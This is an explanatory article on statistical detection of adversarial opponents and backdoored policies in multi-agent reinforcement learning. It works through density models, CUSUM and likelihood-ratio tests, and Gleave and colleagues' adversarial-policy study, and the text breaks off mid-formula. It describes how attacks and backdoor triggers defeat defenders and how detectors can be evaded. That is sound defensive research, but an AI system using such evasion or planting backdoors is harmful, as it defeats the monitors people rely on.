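# Detecting an adversarial opponent with anomaly detection and density models

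## The detection problem and the statistics it uses

Adversary detection, in the study of interacting machine agents, is the task of recognising from an agent's behaviour that it is acting to make another agent fail. An agent here is any program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, such as a simulated wrestler, a traffic signal or a bidding program. At each time step, the agent doing the detecting, called the defender, receives an observation, acts, and gets some information about what the other agent did. From this record, it judges whether the other agent is an ordinary opponent or teammate, or one whose behaviour somebody chose in order to do damage. Most of the methods come from anomaly detection, the branch of statistics that identifies data departing from a normal pattern. Computer security researchers adopted it in the 1980s to detect intruders.

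### The agents and the formal problem

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick actions from what it has observed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), a probability distribution over actions a given the state s of the environment. Agents rarely see the whole state, so they usually choose from a history of partial observations. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, therefore write P(a|H) for the probability that an agent takes action a after history H.

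The adversary is whoever chooses another agent's behaviour to make the defender or its team fail. In a contest, the adversary controls the opponent and may train an adversarial policy, which beats a single fixed defender but need not play well against anyone else. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for simulated robots. In a team, the adversary takes over a teammate, which is then called a compromised agent.

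The literature uses the word "victim" for both parties in the detection problem. Gleave and colleagues use it for the player under attack, who is the defender. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) instead calls the compromised teammate the victim, and this is the agent the others are trying to detect.

The 2023 paper also gives the cleanest formal statement of the problem. Let agent i be the observer and agent j the one under suspicion. The task is to find a function M that takes the history

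o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t, a_t

where each o is an observation by agent i and each a is an action of agent j, and returns 0 if the sequence is normal and 1 if it is abnormal. A later paper by the same group, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pins down "normal": a sequence is normal if it results from agent j following its own policy. The paper also adds a time t₀ at which the attack starts (infinite if there is none), so that the aim becomes to identify the compromised agent as soon as possible after t₀.

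This definition of "normal" depends on what produced the sequence, but the observer sees only the sequence itself. If the normal policy involves any randomness, it may produce an odd run of moves by chance, and an adversary may happen to make ordinary moves. No function M can be right every time, so what matters in practice is how often it flags a normal opponent and how often it misses an adversary.

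### A density model, worked through

A density model is a fitted probability distribution that gives the probability of an observation under normal conditions. Suppose an opponent can advance, hold or retreat. Over 1,000 moves by ordinary opponents, the defender counts 700 advances, 200 holds and 100 retreats. The simplest model assigns these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the values that make the recorded moves most probable. The opponents who made those moves are the reference population, and the model describes only them.

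A new opponent plays advance, advance, hold, advance, advance. If moves are independent, the probability of the run is the product of the five probabilities. Such products shrink quickly, so statisticians add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is called the log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, an advance contributes −0.36, a hold −1.61 and a retreat −2.30, so the run totals −3.04. Another opponent plays retreat, hold, retreat, advance, retreat, which totals −8.87. Longer runs have lower totals whoever plays them, so we divide by the number of moves, which gives −0.61 and −1.77. An opponent who advances, holds and retreats with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 averages about −0.80 per move in the long run. A threshold of −1.4, with an alarm for anything lower, flags the second opponent and passes the first.

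Real detectors need a model whose predictions change with the situation, since a retreat may be rare in open play but routine when an agent is cornered. Kazari and colleagues (2023) train a recurrent neural network, which retains information about earlier inputs, to output new action probabilities at every step. When the network gives three actions equal probability, each has a log-probability of −1.10, although none is surprising. They therefore divide the probability of the observed action by that of the most probable action before taking the logarithm. Every action then scores 0 under an even prediction. If the probabilities of an advance, a hold and a retreat are instead 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 0, −1.25 and −1.95. Averaging the scores over time gives the normality score, which falls as behaviour departs from the model's predictions.

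For continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, a probability density replaces the probability. Kazari and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, predict a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next action, and train the network to maximise the expected log-likelihood of the actions that teammates take in normal operation. The normalised score then reduces to

−½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

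where μ is the predicted mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how widely actions spread in each direction and how they vary together. Up to the factor of one half this is the negative square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the mean in units of normal spread. A deviation of a given size therefore counts for more where behaviour is usually steady.

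The choice of model matters as much as the data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which a model was fitted or trained.) Its Mahalanobis detector works best when normal data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Its kernel density estimate doesn't need that shape, because it places a small bump on every normal data point and adds the bumps up, but it works less well as the number of dimensions grows or if the bumps have the wrong width. Several methods detected corrupted observations with high accuracy, but delayed observations remained difficult to detect. The anomalies were faults injected by the experimenters, not an adversary's attacks, so the results compare the detectors' sensitivity to disturbance and provide little evidence about their resistance to attack.

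All of this assumes that the normal agents' behaviour doesn't change. Albrecht and Stone list whether behaviour is fixed or changing among the basic assumptions of any agent model. A teammate that keeps learning will drift away from a model of its earlier behaviour.

### Error rates, the ROC curve and AUC

Kazari and colleagues (2023) evaluate a detector over episodes, each a complete run of the game or task. The true positive rate is the share of attacked episodes that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless episodes that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, and the true positive rate also depends on the adversary. In the three-action example, with five moves per episode and a threshold of −1.4, the detector flags an ordinary opponent in about 3% of episodes and an adversary that picks its three moves equally often in 48%. Raising the threshold to −1.0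 increases the true positive rate against that adversary to 83%, but it also increases the false positive rate to 20%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked episode as more abnormal than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. In the example, the AUC is about 0.90.

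The detector would be less useful in practice than that figure suggests. If one opponent in a thousand is an adversary, a threshold of −1.4 yields about 60 false alarms for every adversary caught. AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are. Computing AUC also requires both adversarial and normal episodes, so *BARD-MARL* (2026), a study of traffic signals, reports no AUC for its clean condition, where only one class is present.

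A detector with a high AUC still needs a threshold, and setting one requires someone to judge how serious a false alarm is. *BARD-MARL* avoids setting one by giving its detectors the true share of compromised agents and having them flag that share of agents, starting with the highest-ranked. This is a fair way to test a ranking, but a deployed defender would not know the true share. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about one in twenty of those runs scores above it. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves the threshold to the application and allows it to differ between monitored agents.

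### Deciding while play continues

The error rates above hold for a defender that tests once, after five moves. A defender in the middle of a contest wants to test after every move, which raises the false alarm rate. With the threshold still at −1.4, a single hold or retreat on the opening move triggers an alarm, so 30% of ordinary opponents are under suspicion after one move, and later tests can only add to that. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare rerunning a fixed-sample test on a growing record to p-hacking, which is repeating an analysis until it gives a positive result by chance. A defender that tests after every move needs a rule for when to stop and decide that accounts for the repeated tests.

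Their own rule, for games whose state changes during play, extends a framework that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The defender specifies two policies, the expected one and a suspected alternative. After each move, the defender multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by the probability of that move under the alternative divided by its probability under the expected policy. Suppose the alternative picks all three moves equally often. Each retreat then multiplies the total by 3.33, each hold by 1.67 and each advance by 0.48. For the run retreat, hold, retreat, advance, retreat, the total goes 3.3, 5.6, 18.5, 8.8, 29.4. If the opponent is following the expected policy, an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding, however long the game lasts and however often the defender checks the total. In this run, it sounds on the fifth move.

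The speed of detection depends on how different the two policies are, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average increase per move in the logarithm of the total when the alternative is true. In the example, the divergence is 0.32, and the bound that Gauthier and colleagues prove gives an expected wait of at most 13 moves. A defender who cannot name one alternative can average the totals for many candidates and keep the same guarantee against false alarms.

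An attack that starts late is harder. Suppose the opponent first plays the innocent run (advance, advance, hold, advance, advance) and then the suspicious one. After ten moves the average log-likelihood is −1.19, above the threshold, and the likelihood ratio stands at only 2.5, because five moves of good conduct had pushed it down to 0.09. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician Page introduced in 1954, deals with this by refusing to build up credit. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, it is

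g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

where e_t is a measure of surprise at time t, v its normal average and k a small allowance for noise. Take the negative log-likelihood as the surprise, with v = 0.80 and k = 0.3. The sum is back at 0 after the innocent run, then climbs to 3.4 by the tenth move and crosses an alarm level of 3. The drawback is that a cumulative sum left running on ordinary play will sooner or later cross any level. Three retreats in a row would do it here.

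Kazari and colleagues adopt this procedure in their 2025 paper. They note that standard sequential tests do not apply directly, because the predicted distribution changes with the state. The likelihood ratio can account for changing states, but only if the defender knows the expected policy. Their observer instead relies on a learned model's predictions from its own partial view. CUSUM is optimal for independent samples, but their samples are not independent, so they justify using it with experiments.

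For late attacks, detection delay should also be measured. Kazari et al. (2023) report the average number of steps from the start of an attack to its detection, or to the end of the episode if the detector misses it. A detector's score may drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late, attacked steps with early, clean ones would credit the detector for the drift. Mittag and Dazeley (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this error by comparing each score after an anomaly begins with the score of a clean twin run at the same time step.

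### What a detector watches, and what an alarm means

The statistics can be applied to any kind of input. The obvious choice is the other agent's actions, as in the example, though the defender may not see these directly. Albrecht and Stone point out that in robot soccer, an agent has to infer them from changes in the environment.

A defender that runs on a neural network can instead monitor its own activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. Gleave and colleagues fitted a density model to the activations that a normal opponent induces in the attacked player, then measured how probable the activations induced by other opponents were under that model. This requires access only to the defender's own network, not a list of the opponent's moves. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reads the activations of the monitored agents instead, which is feasible for an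 operator who runs the whole team but not against an opponent whose network the defender cannot access.

A detector can also use the defender's own actions. These matter when the defender itself is the danger, for example because its training planted a hidden behaviour that an opponent can set off. Yu and colleagues record the probabilities that a policy gives to each of its actions in clean runs, then measure how far its current probabilities differ from them.

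Whatever the input, the meaning of an alarm depends on the test. A density model by itself flags inputs that are improbable relative to the reference population. A test against a stated policy checks whether the agent is the one expected. Gauthier and colleagues call their version compliance testing. A failure shows that the agent departed from the policy, which could be due to malice, a fault or further learning.

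Deciding whether behavior is harmful also requires a standard of harm. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has one because its agents are subject to regulations. Its detector learns to label an agent "Compliant" or "Defective" from the agent's sequence of rewards and, if necessary, its actions. Where the regulation is a quota on a shared resource, a simple count is enough.

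A defender facing an unknown attack has no rule to check behaviour against and no labelled examples to learn from, but recordings of normal play are easy to get. Most detectors therefore show only that behaviour is unusual or does not fit the expected agent. Treating that behaviour as adversarial is an extra assumption, and it is wrong whenever a harmless, unfamiliar opponent plays oddly.

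## Simulated robot contests: a density model of the defender's activations

Gleave and colleagues tested the same simulated robot defenders against adversaries trained to beat them and against harmless opponents that played oddly. Some of the harmless opponents moved at random, and others were competent but came from outside the reference population. They then used a density model to compare how probable the defender's activations were in each case. Their main purpose was to show that adversarial policies exist and to explain why such policies win. The density model was part of that explanation, but its measurements also indicate how a detector built on such a model would treat each kind of opponent.

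### The games and the attack

The contests run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Trapit Bansal and colleagues created the games in 2018 and published the trained players. Gleave and colleagues used four of these games. In Kick and Defend, a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalkeeper. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

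Bansal's group trained the players in pairs by self-play, in which each player learns by competing against earlier versions of its opponent. Training lasted 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. The release contains three sets of trained players for Kick and Defend, three for Sumo Humans and four for Sumo Ants, but only one for You Shall Not Pass. Researchers can therefore test a defender against a second normal opponent in every game except that one.

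The attacker can play against the defender as often as it likes and observe the defender's actions, but it has no access to the defender's weights or activations. Because the defender's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the defender as part of the environment. Let T give the distribution of the next state when the adversary takes action a_α and the defender takes action a_ν. The adversary then faces the dynamics

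T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

where π_ν is the defender's policy. This reduces the two-player game to a learning problem with one agent, whose goal is to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Gleave and colleagues gave the adversary a positive reward at the end of an episode if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 20 million timesteps. That is 2.9% of the shortest training run among the defenders and 1.5% of the longest, and it took about eight hours on four processor cores.

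### How the adversaries win

In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker beats the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversary beats the same runner in 86% without ever standing up. It lies on the ground in contorted positions while the runner loses its balance. The adversary in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that neither adversary touches the defender.

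In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One defender fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of episodes against the other two defenders, less than the best normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues blinded the defender to test whether the adversaries win by physical interference or through what the defender observes. They replaced its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of an episode, and changed nothing else. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of episodes, but it did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary therefore wins by moving its body into positions that cause the defender's network to output bad actions, so that network is a sensible place to look for signs of attack.

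Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have the same effect, using one that takes random actions and one that applies no control. These opponents won less than 1% of episodes in the Sumo games and You Shall Not Pass, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. Most defenders could therefore cope with opponents unlike any they had trained against, and failed only against an opponent optimised to beat them.

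The attack worked poorly in Sumo Ants. The study suggests that a defender is more vulnerable when it observes more dimensions that the adversary controls, and an ant's joint positions have 15 dimensions while a humanoid's have 24. The result fits that hypothesis, but ants and humanoids also differ in how easily they fall, so one pair of games cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

### The Gaussian mixture model

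A running robot cycles through distinct postures, and its network's activations may form a separate cluster for each. A single Gaussian models such data badly. Suppose one activation stays near 0 while the left foot is down and near 10 while the right foot is down, with a standard deviation of 1 in each phase and equal time in both. A single Gaussian fitted to these data peaks at 5, a value that almost never occurs. Its log-density is −2.55 at 5 and −3.03 at 0, so 5 gets a more normal score than 0, even though the activation is often near 0.

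A Gaussian mixture model avoids this by adding several Gaussians together:

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is a vector of d activations, and each component k has a mean μₖ, a covariance matrix Σₖ and a weight wₖ. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The density of each component is

N(x; μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With one component at 0 and another at 10, the log-density in the example becomes −1.6 at 0 and −13.4 at 5, so the mixture correctly assigns low probability to the gap between the clusters.

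The standard way to fit a mixture is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Given a current guess at the components, the first step computes how much of each recorded vector x belongs to component k:

rₖ(x) = wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

The second step recalculates every component's weight, mean and covariance from the data, with each vector counting in proportion to rₖ(x). No round lowers the likelihood of the recorded data, and the procedure stops when the likelihood's increase becomes negligible. It can converge to a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

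Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the two feed-forward layers in the defender's policy network. Each layer has 64 units, which makes 128 numbers per timestep. They recorded 20,000 timesteps of one defender against each opponent, then fitted the mixture to activations from games against a single normal opponent, which was the entire reference population.

They tried 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 components, each with two kinds of covariance matrix. A diagonal matrix records only how widely each activation varies. A full matrix also records how activations vary together, so it can flag a moment when one unit is high and another low if the two normally rise and fall in step. To choose among the ten combinations, they used the average log-likelihood of held-out data and the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC),

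BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

where m is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better, and the first term penalises large models. Twenty components with full covariance had the lowest BIC and the highest held-out likelihood for most combinations of game and defender, and came second for the rest.

### The size of the model and its data

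The model has many parameters for the amount of data. A symmetric 128 × 128 covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, and the mean adds 128, so each component has 8,384 parameters. The 20 components and their 19 free weights have 167,699 in total, compared with 5,139 for the diagonal version. Even if all 20,000 timesteps against the normal opponent were used in the fit, each component would have on average only 1,000 vectors from which to estimate its 8,384 parameters.

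With n at 20,000, the BIC penalty is about 1.66 million for the full-covariance model and 51,000 for the diagonal one. Full covariance therefore gets the better BIC only if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than about 40 per timestep, which it did for most combinations of game and defender. This may be because the 128 activations are strongly correlated, as one would expect in a network that controls a single body. However, BIC assumes that the timesteps are independent observations, which they are not.

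A robot's posture barely changes from one timestep to the next, so neighbouring activation vectors are nearly identical. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and decays geometrically with the time between vectors, n timesteps give an estimate of an average about as precise as one from n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent timesteps. Gleave and colleagues don't report a correlation, but if it were 0.9, for example, the 20,000 timesteps would be equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. A component's share of 1,000 would be equivalent to about 53, fewer than the number of dimensions the component has to describe.

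BIC treats near-identical timesteps as independent data, so it favours large models more than it should. Held-out likelihood can correct for this if the held-out timesteps come from separate episodes. Otherwise, a model that has memorised the training episodes will also score well on the held-out timesteps. The paper does not specify how the researchers split the data.

Overfitting of this kind would make the detector's region of normal behaviour too small. The model would fit the recorded episodes so tightly that it would give ordinary play outside them a low likelihood. The recording may contain fairly few episodes. If an episode lasts 200 timesteps, for instance, 20,000 timesteps contain 100 episodes, all against the same opponent.

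### What the activations showed

The adversary induced the least likely activations under the density model, and the random opponent induced only slightly more likely ones. Normal opponents not used to fit the model induced activations almost as likely as held-out data from the one used to fit it. The exception was Sumo Humans, where the two unfamiliar normal opponents induced activations as unlikely as the random opponent did.

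The good result for unfamiliar opponents outside Sumo Humans is evidence against severe overfitting in those games. If the mixture had memorised its training recording, play against a new opponent should have looked much more anomalous than held-out play against the old one. But the evidence is thin, because You Shall Not Pass has no second normal opponent. At most three of the four games can therefore test how the model handles unfamiliar but competent play, and in one of them, Sumo Humans, it scored such play as anomalous as random flailing.

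The model may have failed in Sumo Humans because the other wrestlers use different techniques, which put the defender in positions that the first wrestler never did. It may also have been fitted to too few episodes, since both players start at random positions. Fitting the mixture to two of the wrestlers and testing it on the third would help to separate these explanations, because adding a second wrestler should fix the problem if the cause was fitting to only one.

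The random opponent poses a different problem, which more data would not solve. Its activations are nearly as improbable as the adversary's, yet it almost never wins in the Sumo games and You Shall Not Pass. A threshold low enough to pass it would have to fit into the narrow gap between the two, and there is no evidence that the next adversary would also fall below that threshold. In Kick and Defend, where the random opponent wins up to half its episodes, an alarm would at least flag an opponent that the defender handles poorly. Log-likelihood measures how unfamiliar the defender's internal state is, and the win rates show that an opponent can cause unfamiliar activations without being dangerous. The later discussion of unusual but harmless play covers some general reasons for this.

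Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat map so that near neighbours stay close together. For a defender in Kick and Defend, the activations against the adversary, the random opponent and a normal opponent fell in clearly separate regions. They were most spread out against the adversary and least spread out against the normal opponent. A detector might use that spread as a second signal, for example by measuring how far the activations range over a few seconds. The map alone can't establish that this would work, because distances on a t-SNE map depend on a setting called perplexity, and the researchers chose the value that gave the clearest picture.

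The study doesn't compare activations with raw observations either. A blocker lying on the floor has unusual joint positions, and a density model of those positions might recognise it without access to any network. Activations could work better if the network amplifies the features that influence its actions and discards the rest, or worse if it discards the feature that distinguishes an adversary. Gleave describes the adversarial observations as lying among naturally occurring data, but "natural" here means that another player can produce them by moving its body, and such observations can still be very rare in normal play.

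### From a difference in averages to a decision

Gleave and colleagues compared average log-likelihoods over thousands of timesteps. They did not build a detector, set a threshold or report a false positive rate. A defender has to decide about one opponent during one episode, and two averages can differ clearly even when the scores of individual episodes overlap. The averages also don't show how long a defender would have to wait for a reliable verdict. Runners in You Shall Not Pass can fall early, so a correct alarm may come too late to help.

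The win rates in You Shall Not Pass can be used to estimate how good a detector would have to be if the runner responded to an alarm by blinding itself to the opponent's position. Blinding raises the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%, a gain of 85 percentage points, but lowers its win rate against the normal blocker from 53% to 22%, a loss of 31 points. Blinding therefore raises the runner's expected win rate only when the probability that the opponent is an adversary exceeds 31/(31 + 85), or about 27%.

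An alarm is worth heeding only if it raises the probability that the opponent is an adversary to at least 27%. If one opponent in a thousand is an adversary, a detector that catches every adversary can have a false positive rate of at most 0.27%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,100 independent harmless episodes without a false alarm. If one opponent in ten were an adversary, the detector could raise false alarms in about 30% of harmless episodes. Whether a density model is good enough therefore depends heavily on how common adversaries are where the defender plays. These figures assume that the alarm sounds at the start of the episode, and a later alarm would be less useful.

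Blinding would also interfere with the detector, because a blinded network's activations no longer respond directly to the opponent's position. The defender would have to run a second, unblinded copy of its network to tell whether the danger had passed.

Gleave and colleagues tested a different defence: further training the defender against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary no longer played well against the normal blocker. A second runner, which faced the adversary in half its episodes and the normal blocker in the other half, lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the original runner. (The 86% and 47% given earlier for the original runner also come from the paper, which is inconsistent by a point.) When they repeated their attack on the retrained runners, they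 found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

Further training changes the defender's network, so a density model of its activations has to be fitted again afterwards. The new adversaries would be a demanding test for that model because they win by physical contact instead of by confusing the defender from a distance. The study reports no activation densities for them. All the adversaries were rewarded only for the result, so they had no reason to keep the defender's activations looking normal. An attacker may also be able to read those activations. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) found that an attacker with this access in simulated football learned a stronger attack in a fraction of the time.

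### Detectors built on activation density

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides a decision rule based on activation density for agents that play Atari video games. It covers three kinds of abnormal state: random noise, adversarial perturbations and states from outside the training distribution. The method groups normal states by the action the agent chooses and fits a Gaussian to the activations in the network's penultimate layer for each action. This resembles a mixture model in which each recorded state's component is already known, so the fit doesn't need expectation–maximisation.

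A new state's score is based on the squared Mahalanobis distance of its features from the fitted mean. If the features are Gaussian and the estimates are accurate, the squared distance from the correct mean follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, so a threshold can be set without any examples of attacks. With 50 features, the squared distance averages 50 in normal operation, and an alarm at 67.5 should have a false positive rate of 5% per state.

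That rate is only as reliable as the Gaussian assumption. In many networks the activations can't fall below zero and are often exactly zero, which a Gaussian can't reproduce. A few extreme abnormal states in the training data can also inflate the estimated covariance so much that similar states no longer stand out. The 2021 framework therefore includes a robust Mahalanobis distance, which uses estimates of the mean and covariance that are less sensitive to outliers.

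A revised version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), adds a threshold that doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption and extends the experiments to classical control tasks and driving. The threshold comes from conformal inference, which ranks a new score among scores from known normal cases. With 999 normal scores and a target false positive rate of 5%, the basic method raises an alarm when a new score is higher than the 950th smallest. If the new case is normal and interchangeable with the 999, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

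In the robot contests, the condition of interchangeability would matter most. Scores from successive timesteps of one episode are not interchangeable with scores from a new episode, so a defender would do better to compute one score per episode and rank those. Even then, an unfamiliar opponent breaks the condition. In Sumo Humans, a threshold calibrated on the first wrestler would have had the guaranteed false positive rate against that wrestler, but the guarantee would not have covered the other two, who induced activations as unlikely as those induced by the random opponent. Fitting one Gaussian per action would also need some adjustment, because the robots choose continuous joint forces instead of picking from a short list of actions.

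The Atari experiments also don't show how such a detector performs against an opponent. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) describe the 2021 method as a traditional anomaly detector applied to a dataset of feature vectors. They object that it judges each observation separately and that the anomalies used to test it are artificial. Frames from a different game look so different that an ordinary vision model could probably pick them out, and an attacker who can edit the agent's observations directly has unrealistic powers. This criticism is fair, though it concerns the tests more than the statistic. An adversary in a robot contest can change what the defender observes only by moving, and its effect builds up over many timesteps.

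Müller and colleagues propose harder problems, including anomalies that another learning agent controls, which is what an adversarial policy is. They ask for few false alarms and a short delay before detection, the two quantities missing from the activation study. They also state a formal goal. If c stands for a context in which the agent operates, a detector needs a density p such that

p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′

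We can treat each opponent as a context, with all the trained wrestlers as normal and the random opponent as anomalous. The mixture model then fails to separate normal from anomalous opponents in Sumo Humans, because it ranks two of the wrestlers no higher than the random opponent. This test also depends on which opponents we decide are normal. If we consider the random opponent harmless to the defender, it should be above the threshold too, along with the wrestlers.

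Müller and colleagues raise another concern that applies to activations in particular. Researchers often try to make agents robust by training their networks to ignore irrelevant changes in the surroundings. If this works, the network produces similar activations in familiar and unfamiliar situations, which leaves a density model with less to detect. They write that it is an open question whether agents that generalise well also make worse detectors. The worst case for a defender would be a network whose monitored layers show no sign of an attack but which still responds to the attack with bad actions.

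### Newer detectors that model transitions

More recent detectors tend to examine how the situation changes from one timestep to the next. Mittag and colleagues compare this approach with density models on equal terms in a lunar lander benchmark, although they score the lander's eight observed quantities instead of activations. They fitted each detector to 30 clean episodes and tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. The fault started at step 166, and episodes lasted at most 500 steps.

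The best detector on average was a dynamics model, with an AUC of 0.874. It consists of several neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among a set of sampled predictions. A detector based on statistics of short time windows reached 0.839, kernel density estimation 0.730, and the Mahalanobis detector 0.649. These averages weight the nine faults equally, so a different selection of faults could change the ranking. The benchmark also has only eight dimensions, which makes kernel density estimation easier than it would be on a layer of 128 activations.

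The density detectors' clearest weakness appeared when the researchers replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation is a normal state, so a model that scores states one at a time has no anomaly to detect. The mixture model in the robot study is similarly limited because it scores each timestep's activations separately. An opponent could in principle escape detection by leading the defender's network through individually ordinary states in an abnormal order. A recurrent network might reveal this through its memory, but Gleave and colleagues took their 128 activations from the feed-forward layers.

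Mittag and Dazeley point out that a transition model that predicts the next state without the action as an input has to average over all the actions the agent might have taken. Its predictions become broad, and an abnormal outcome can fall within them. Giving their model the action improved discrimination by only 0.010, but it shortened the detection delay by six steps and lowered the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. They attribute the small gain in discrimination to policies that nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action added little information.

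In a contest, the next state also depends on what the opponent does. A defender can give its model its own action, but the model must still average over the actions that opponents took in the reference population. A large prediction error could then mean that the opponent acted unlike that population, which the defender wants to detect, or that something went wrong with the defender's own body. Detectors developed for the robot contests after the activation study instead monitor the actions that the defender chooses.

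## Opponents that trigger a hidden behaviour: watching one's own actions

When someone else trains a defender's policy, an adversary can plant a backdoor during training that later makes the defender lose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular event, called the trigger. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built backdoors into players for the simulated robot contests and used a short run of the opponent's moves as the trigger. The moves are legal, and Wang and colleagues report that observers could not spot them by eye.

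Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, write the tampered policy as

π(s) = π_fail(s) if triggered, π_win(s) otherwise

where π_win plays normally and π_fail tries to lose quickly. One network holds both behaviours in its weights, so a user who inspects the program finds no suspicious branch. Ordinary test games may not expose the backdoor either. In You Shall Not Pass, a tampered player won 49.9% of games without the trigger, and an untampered one won 49.5%. With the trigger, the tampered player won 17.0%. Across four games, the trigger lowered the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Further training on normal games recovered part of the loss in three of them and made the fourth slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backdoor survives because normal games seldom contain the trigger.

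A user can search for the trigger before deploying the policy. Guo and colleagues train an opponent that is rewarded for lowering the suspect policy's reward, and they treat the policy as tampered with if this opponent finds moves that make the policy collapse. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores possible sequences of moves. Yu and colleagues' detector, BehaviorGuard, needs no such search because it monitors the defender's own action probabilities during play.

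### Behavioural drift

BehaviorGuard rests on the premise that a backdoor must shift a policy's action probabilities to work reliably, whatever the trigger looks like. Yu and colleagues first run the policy in clean conditions. For each action k, they record the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the policy gives to that action. During play, the behavioural drift score at time t is

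BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

where pₜₖ is the current probability of action k and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a defender's policy gives advance, hold and retreat average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in clean play, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.05. If it now gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probabilities lie 2, 1.25 and 2 standard deviations from their means, and the drift score is 4.8. Clean play averages 1.5, because each of the three squared terms averages 1. The means and standard deviations ignore the situation, so a retreat in the open scores no higher than a retreat in a corner.

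Since a single high drift score may be due to chance, BehaviorGuard summarises the whole episode with two numbers, the average score and the tail share, which is the proportion of steps with unusual scores. It fits a kernel density estimate to the episode's scores and treats a step as unusual if the density at its score falls below a cut-off. Yu and colleagues set the cut-off at the 5th percentile of the densities in clean play. In four Atari games with a single learning agent, the two numbers gave AUCs above 0.90.

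### The density change rate

In a contest, the opponent influences what the defender does, so drift scores vary widely even in clean play. Yu and colleagues found that a backdoor spread the scores out in the Atari game Breakout but clustered them unusually tightly in Sumo Humans. Tight clustering leaves fewer steps in low-density regions, so the tail share can fall during an attack. A detector that raises an alarm only when the tail share is high would miss such an attack.

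BehaviorGuard therefore uses a third number in contests. If dₜ is the estimated density at the drift score of step t, the density change rate is the average over the episode of

|dₜ − dₜ₋₁|

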